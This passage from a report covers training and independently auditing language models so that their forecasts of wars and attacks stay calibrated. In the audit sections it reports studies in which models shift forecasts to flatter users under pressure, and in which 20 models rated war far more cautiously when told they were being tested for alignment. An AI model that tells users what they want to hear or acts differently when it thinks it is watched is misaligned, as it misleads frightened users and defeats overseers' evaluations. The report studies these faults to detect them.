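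The wording needs to vary within each column. If every forecasting question in the training data began "How likely", the model could learn to answer any question that begins that way, including the one about the overdose. Some of the harmless requests should also sound alarming, such as "Are they going to kill us all?" from someone who has just read the news. This method is promising but untested for forecasts, and a model could still fail on a kind of plan missing from the pairs.

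### Holding an estimate under pressure

If a frightened user writes, "There's going to be a war, isn't there?", the reward model may score a reply that agrees higher than one that doesn't. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research in which matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Fein and colleagues reduced their reward models' bias against hedging by removing one pattern of internal activity, but the bias toward agreement was too complex to remove that way.

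In principle, the Brier score discourages a model from changing its forecast to match a user's emotions. If the chance of war is 10% and the user's fear contains no new information, raising the forecast to 30% adds 0.04 to the expected loss. But a single outcome is a noisy measure of such a small difference. A developer could instead ask the same question in a neutral, a frightened and a dismissive tone, and penalize the squared gaps between the answers. The developer can compute this penalty without waiting to see whether the war happens.

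That penalty alone could teach the model to ignore new evidence. A user who writes "The embassy told us this morning to leave" has given it a reason to raise its estimate. The training data should include pairs in which one user repeats a fear and another reports news, with the same emotion in both, and the model should be rewarded for changing its estimate only in response to the news. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) proposes a similar use of contrasting examples to correct the reward model.

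The model also needs practice with users who demand precision. In a practice conversation, the user could ask four times for the exact day of an attack, as The Jerusalem Post did. Training would reward the model for giving the same probability for the same period each time, or for naming the most likely day and stating its small probability.

Correcting one bias can strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that reward models rely on several misleading features, so if a developer removes the reward for agreeing with the user, training may favor longer answers instead. The model would then keep its forecast of a war at 5% when a user disagrees, but add three persuasive paragraphs about troop movements.

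### Too few wars

Many of the questions in these studies have little to do with violence. Of the training questions Afifi and colleagues used, 40% were about politics and 34% about cryptocurrency and finance. A model can become well calibrated on such a mixture and still be wrong about wars, because wars are too rare to affect its average score.

Correcting a small error about a rare event takes many cases. If the true chance of war is 2% and a model estimates 4%, the mistake raises its average squared error by only 0.0004 per question. A developer would need about 800 independent questions, with about 16 wars among them, to clearly distinguish that increase from luck. Scoring forecasts on several dates doesn't solve this, since four forecasts about one crisis still have only one outcome.

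Feedback is also slow, since a question about a war before 2030 may not resolve until the model is obsolete. Training on past events avoids the wait, but old questions stop being useful as newer models' training data includes the answers. To get more questions, Chandak and colleagues generated about 52,000 from news articles. Despite careful instructions, more than 40% of the questions they had selected contained the answer, and training on unfiltered questions made the model worse.

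The strictest approach is to train only on questions that are still open. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) did this, so the model could not find the outcomes by searching, but its reinforcement learning used only 680 questions. Another option, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) discusses, is to train towards market prices. A market price is available before the question resolves and is less noisy than a single yes-or-no outcome. But the model would also learn the market's mistakes, and many of the questions users ask have no market.

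Live training has a further risk once many people use the model, because its forecasts could affect the outcomes that determine its reward. A developer can avoid this by scoring only practice forecasts that nobody outside the company sees. The reward would still measure only accuracy, so someone would have to judge separately whether publishing the same forecast to many frightened people would do harm.

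## How can outsiders check what a model does?

A developer may say that its model gives honest probabilities and refuses to assess violent plans, but a user can't confirm this from a few conversations. An outside group could confirm it by asking the model several thousand carefully chosen questions and publishing the results.

### What OpenAI's own test covers

In March 2026 OpenAI released a test of how closely its models follow its Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that cover 225 clauses. Each conversation has a note on what compliance means in that case. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, reads the Model Spec, the note and the tested model's reply, and scores the reply from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the reply passes if the median score is 6 or 7.

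GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Some improvement was likely anyway, because OpenAI had changed the document since it trained the older models.

These scores are weak evidence about forecasts of violence. The test averages fewer than three conversations per clause, and a model that follows a clause half the time has a one in eight chance of passing three in a row. The conversations are also simple and everyday, and none includes a user who keeps demanding the date of an attack. Guo and Wolfe warn readers not to take the absolute scores too seriously, since they aren't weighted by importance or by how often each situation comes up. OpenAI also wrote the rules, approved the questions and built the grader. Outside auditors can choose their own questions and test for behavior that no company has promised, such as the draft rule given earlier.

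### Step 1: Ask matched questions

An auditor can write pairs of questions that differ only in subject, such as "Will there be a coup in Mali before July?" and "Will Mali sign a trade deal with Turkey before July?" If the model gives a percentage for trade deals but calls coups "hard to predict", the subject probably explains the difference. The two events should be about equally likely and get similar news coverage, because otherwise the model could have a good reason to treat them differently.

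Graders then sort the replies into refusals, hedges, verbal probabilities, numbers and the other forms in the first section's table. Suppose the model refuses 10% of the trade questions and 20% of the coup questions. The auditor needs about 200 different questions on each subject for an 80% chance of detecting that gap. Asking one question 200 times shows only how the model treats that question.

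Models often don't give a number even when the user demands one. *CheatBench* (2026), a test of cheating and related faults in AI systems, asked for the odds that the "AI bubble" would burst within five years and told the model to "just give me one number". Claude Fable, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi each gave a single number in 14–43 of 100 replies. The remaining replies contained a range, a hedge or no estimate, and *CheatBench* left them out of the score. An audit of forecasts should count such replies, and should count ranges separately from hedges, since a range is often the better answer.

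Loaded words can make a comparison between two questions unreliable. When Muki and Owolabi added phrases that made an armed group or army seem less legitimate, small models changed up to 66.7% of their classifications of violent events in Cameroon and 34.2% in Nigeria. If one question uses "regime" and the other uses "government", the auditor can't tell whether the subject or the word changed the answer.

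Auditors can compare only the subjects they think of, but software can search for others. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had one model look for patterns in another's behavior. The first model proposes a pattern, such as that the second stops hedging when users ask about cooking. It sends a batch of test questions, checks the results statistically, then drops the pattern or collects more evidence. A final filter keeps the expected share of false patterns among those reported to 10% or less.

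In a search for when GPT-4o mini answers without hedging, the method found about 12 patterns per run using 600 questions, and 11.7 of them held up on new questions. When asked to describe its own behavior, GPT-4o mini suggested 7.5 patterns per run, and fewer than one held up. So an auditor shouldn't rely on a model's own account of when it hedges. GPT-4o mini is old and the search wasn't about forecasts, but auditors could use the same method to check whether a current model hedges more about some countries than others.

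### Step 2: Score forecasts made before the outcome

An auditor can ask the model for probabilities of events that haven't happened yet, specify exactly how each question will be resolved, and save the answers. To prove later that nobody altered them, the auditor can publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that would change if anyone edited a single character. The file can stay private until the forecast period ends, which avoids publishing hundreds of war forecasts while they could still frighten people. Forecasting benchmarks also score predictions made in advance, but an audit should use the consumer app and phrase questions as users do.

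Wars are so rare that this step needs many questions. Suppose a model gives a 1% chance to each of a large set of possible wars, and the true rate is 3%. The auditor wants an 80% chance of catching the error and at most a 5% risk of wrongly faulting a model whose 1% is correct. The usual formula for the number of independent questions is

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842 × √(0.03 × 0.97)) / (0.03 − 0.01)]² ≈ 236

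The 1.645 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.842 to the 80% chance. The formula gives roughly 240 questions, but it is approximate when few wars occur, and an exact calculation gives 262. With that many questions, the auditor should expect between two and three wars if the model is right and about eight if the true rate is 3%. The auditor would fault the model if six or more wars broke out.

Those questions have to be independent, but wars in the same region are linked. The Iran war drew in nine countries, so one mistake could count as nine separate errors. If the questions come in regional groups of ten, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the auditor needs 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many questions, or about 730. There are probably not that many plausible new wars to ask about while a model is still in use.

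An auditor could test forecasts of more common events, such as deadly clashes or riots, within months, because distinguishing a true rate of 30% from a stated 20% takes only about 110 independent questions. A model that does badly on those forecasts probably shouldn't be trusted on wars, but doing well on them doesn't prove that its 1% for a war is right.

### Step 3: Check that the answers fit together

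An auditor can check for some errors without waiting for any outcome. The chance of a war and the chance of no war must sum to 100%, and a war before 2030 can't be less likely than a war before 2028. The auditor should ask each question in a separate conversation, because within one conversation a model can make its second answer match its first.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built tests for ten consistency rules. They score each inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's forecasts. A pair of answers fails if it is at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed on 52–58% of pairs of forecasts for an event and its opposite. It also failed 18–27% of the time on the rule that an event can't be more likely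 than something it implies, which is the rule that covers longer periods.

The test is stricter for rare events. A model that gives war a 2% chance and peace a 93% chance fails, while one that gives them 50% and 55% passes, although both sums are five points away from 100%. The stricter standard makes sense because a 93% chance of peace implies a 7% chance of war, more than three times the 2% the model gave directly. A family that would leave if the chance of war reached 5% would stay after the first answer and leave after the second.

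Newer models still give inconsistent forecasts. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 with a news search. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite typically missed adding up to 100% by about 22 points (an average squared error of 0.047). The researchers then trained a second model to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts and revise them together. This cut the inconsistencies by 82–90% and improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138.

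By contrast, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models did very well on two measures of consistency. A likely reason is that they gave probabilities for all of an event's possible outcomes at once, whereas users ask one question at a time.

Consistent answers can still be wrong. A model that gives every event a 50% chance passes the test on opposites. When Yuan and colleagues had a model without special training reconcile the forecasts, it removed every inconsistency but made the Brier score 4% worse. Paleka and colleagues found the test on conditional forecasts most informative. If a model gives talks a 30% chance of collapsing, and war a 12% chance if they collapse, it should give a 3.6% chance that both happen. On one set of questions, errors on this test had a correlation of 0.92 with Brier scores across the models. For the test on opposites, the correlation was 0.60 on one set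 and −0.36 on another.

These checks are most useful for distant events, such as a war before 2050, because the auditor has almost no other way to find mistakes.

### Step 4: Keep asking

To test whether a model changes its answer under pressure, an auditor asks for the chance of an attack within a month, then insists three times that it must be higher. In another version, the auditor demands the exact day, as The Jerusalem Post did. The auditor also asks the same question in several fresh conversations to see how much the answer varies without pressure.

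In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in four-turn conversations where the user asked a question, then pushed a particular answer three times. Plain repetition led the models to adopt that answer in 15.0% of conversations, and emotional appeals were no more effective. The rate depended mostly on the kind of question. Across all forms of pressure, models endorsed the user's personal choices in 77.0% of conversations but accepted an exact value for something unknowable in only 8.0%. A question about the date of a surprise attack is closest to the questions about unknowable values.

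That experiment recorded whether a model adopted the user's answer. It would not detect a shift from 5% to 15% when the user insisted on 40%, so an audit of forecasts should measure the change in percentage points. *BASIL* (2025) measures sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, in a similar way.

*CheatBench* tested whether models change their forecasts when a user states an opinion. It used seven questions about technology, such as whether an Alzheimer's treatment will be approved by 2040. In some versions, the user claimed to work in the field and to expect the event later than most people do (a skeptic) or sooner (a believer). Claude Fable, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini moved their forecasts 22–34% of the way to 0% for a skeptic, but only 1–7% of the way to 100% for a believer. DeepSeek moved about halfway in both cases. If a model's neutral forecast was 20%, a skeptic would get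 13–16% from the first three models and about 10% from DeepSeek. These shifts are probably larger than usual, because the test used questions on which models had already shifted in earlier tests. Part of the shift could also be justified, since an expert's opinion is some evidence.

As in training, some of the conversations should include real news, so that a model can't pass by never changing its forecast. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) combines resistance to pressure and acceptance of valid corrections in one score, because a model that concedes less to pressure also accepts fewer valid corrections. Suppose model A changes its forecast in 5% of conversations where the user merely insists and 10% of those with real news, while model B does so in 15% and 90%. Model B is much more useful in a crisis, even though it gives in to pressure more often.

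The auditor should repeat this step for each new model. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) cites recent benchmarks in which the newest models give in to users less.

### Step 5: Change who is asking

People on opposite sides of a conflict often ask about it in different languages. *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT* (Steinert and Kazenwadel, 2025) asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in each of 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds. It asked each question 50 times in each side's language. On average, the estimates were 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish.

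GPT-3.5 was also more likely to deny that an attack had happened, or to describe a different one, when asked in the attacker's language. It gave 50 such answers in Hebrew and seven in Arabic, and 52 in Turkish and none in Kurdish. The Arabic estimates weren't accurate either, since they were well above the death tolls in Arabic news reports. A small rerun with GPT-4 showed the same pattern. The questions were about past events, and both models are old, but a current model that learned from the same unequal coverage could give two neighbors who ask in different languages different probabilities of war.

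An auditor should translate each forecasting question, have native speakers check the translations, and ask every version with web search on and off. If the answers differ between languages only with search on, the cause is probably different news in each language. Including models from several countries also makes sense. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025) audited four leading models and found that DeepSeek favored China, although it also rated some Western leaders highly.

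Next, the auditor adds a sentence such as "I'm Taiwanese", "I'm from Beijing" or "I'm terrified" and leaves the rest of the question unchanged. The model's estimate of the chance of an invasion should stay the same. The tone and practical advice can change, so graders should score them separately from the probability. The auditor should also swap the two countries in each question and check that the form of the answer stays the same.

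### Step 6: Include requests the model should refuse

The audit needs some requests to rank violent plans or rate the lethality of suicide methods. These should be paired with harmless questions like those in the previous section's table, so that a model can't get a perfect score by refusing everything. Graders should count a ranking in words as a failure, even if it contains no numbers. For the suicide questions, they should also check whether the model asks about the user's safety. In some conversations, the user should build up to the harmful request gradually.

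A model that refuses all of 300 harmful requests could still have a true failure rate as high as 1%, which could mean many failures across hundreds of millions of users. The auditor should report any failure privately to the developer and never publish the assessment the model gave.

### Why the audit shouldn't look like a test

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked 20 models to imagine leading a country and to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. The scenarios varied the chance of success, public support, casualties and cost. Half the prompts began with an extra sentence, "You are tested for alignment with human values". All 20 models gave lower ratings with that sentence, and the average fell from 20.7 to 7.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 26.8 to almost zero.

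The sentence also changed what the ratings depended on. The chance of success had the most influence in 17 models without the sentence, while civilian casualties did in 12 models with it.

These were decisions about starting a war rather than forecasts of one, and few auditors would announce a test so openly. But a model might also recognize a test from forty neatly worded questions about coups, and answer more cautiously than it does with ordinary users. The auditor should write the way users do, including typos, and mix the questions with requests about recipes and travel. Chupilkin recommends comparing obvious tests with less obvious ones, so the auditor could repeat some questions after telling the model that it is being tested. If the answers change, results from tests that models can easily recognize deserve less trust.

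### Who could run it, and what they should publish

A university group, a government AI institute or a consumer organization could do most of this now. Chupilkin, a lone academic, collected 12,800 answers through the paid connection that companies offer to programmers. But that connection usually leaves out the app's hidden instructions, memory and search settings. Yang and colleagues sent no hidden instructions, so they measured the underlying models rather than the assistants people use. An audit meant for users also has to test the app.

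| Access | What it lets the auditor check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts and programmers' access | All six steps | Whether the developer changed the model midway |
| Fixed model versions and the app's hidden instructions | Whether the model, the search or the instructions caused a result | What real users ask |
| Counts from real conversations | How often people ask about wars and deaths, and what form of answer they get | What they believe afterwards |

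Giving auditors access to conversation logs raises privacy problems because the logs include sensitive messages, such as those from people whose mothers are dying. The developer could run the auditor's sorting software on its own computers and share only the totals. To check those totals, the auditor could have a known number of conversations with the model from its own accounts and see whether the software counts them correctly.

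The auditor should publish its plan before starting, including what will count as a failure, so that it can't choose the most striking results afterwards. The final report should give a margin of error for every rate, disclose the funding, and include the raw replies, except for dangerous ones. The auditor should label each reply with the date, the model version and whether it came from the app. People should also grade a sample of the replies, since *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) notes that researchers often rely on automated graders without comparing them with human judgment. The auditor should keep about half the questions secret for the next audit, because developers could train their models on public ones.

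### What none of these audits measures

All six steps examine only the model's replies, not what people believe after reading them. Even if a model gave a well-calibrated 20% in every language and under any pressure, many users might still take it to mean that the event won't happen.

Researchers could test how the form of an answer affects people by asking them how likely they think a particular war is, randomly showing each person a number, a range, a verbal probability, a hedge or a refusal, and then asking again. A second survey a week later could ask what they remember and whether they did anything because of it, such as changing a trip. If people's estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting an average difference of five points between two forms takes about 400 people per form, or 2,000 in total, who would be far easier to find than 730 possible wars.

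Opposite reactions could cancel out in the average, for example if a refusal calms half of the readers and alarms the rest, so the researchers should report the whole spread of answers. Paid volunteers reading about a distant war may also react differently from a family that can hear explosions, but it would be hard to justify giving that family a vague answer for the sake of an experiment.
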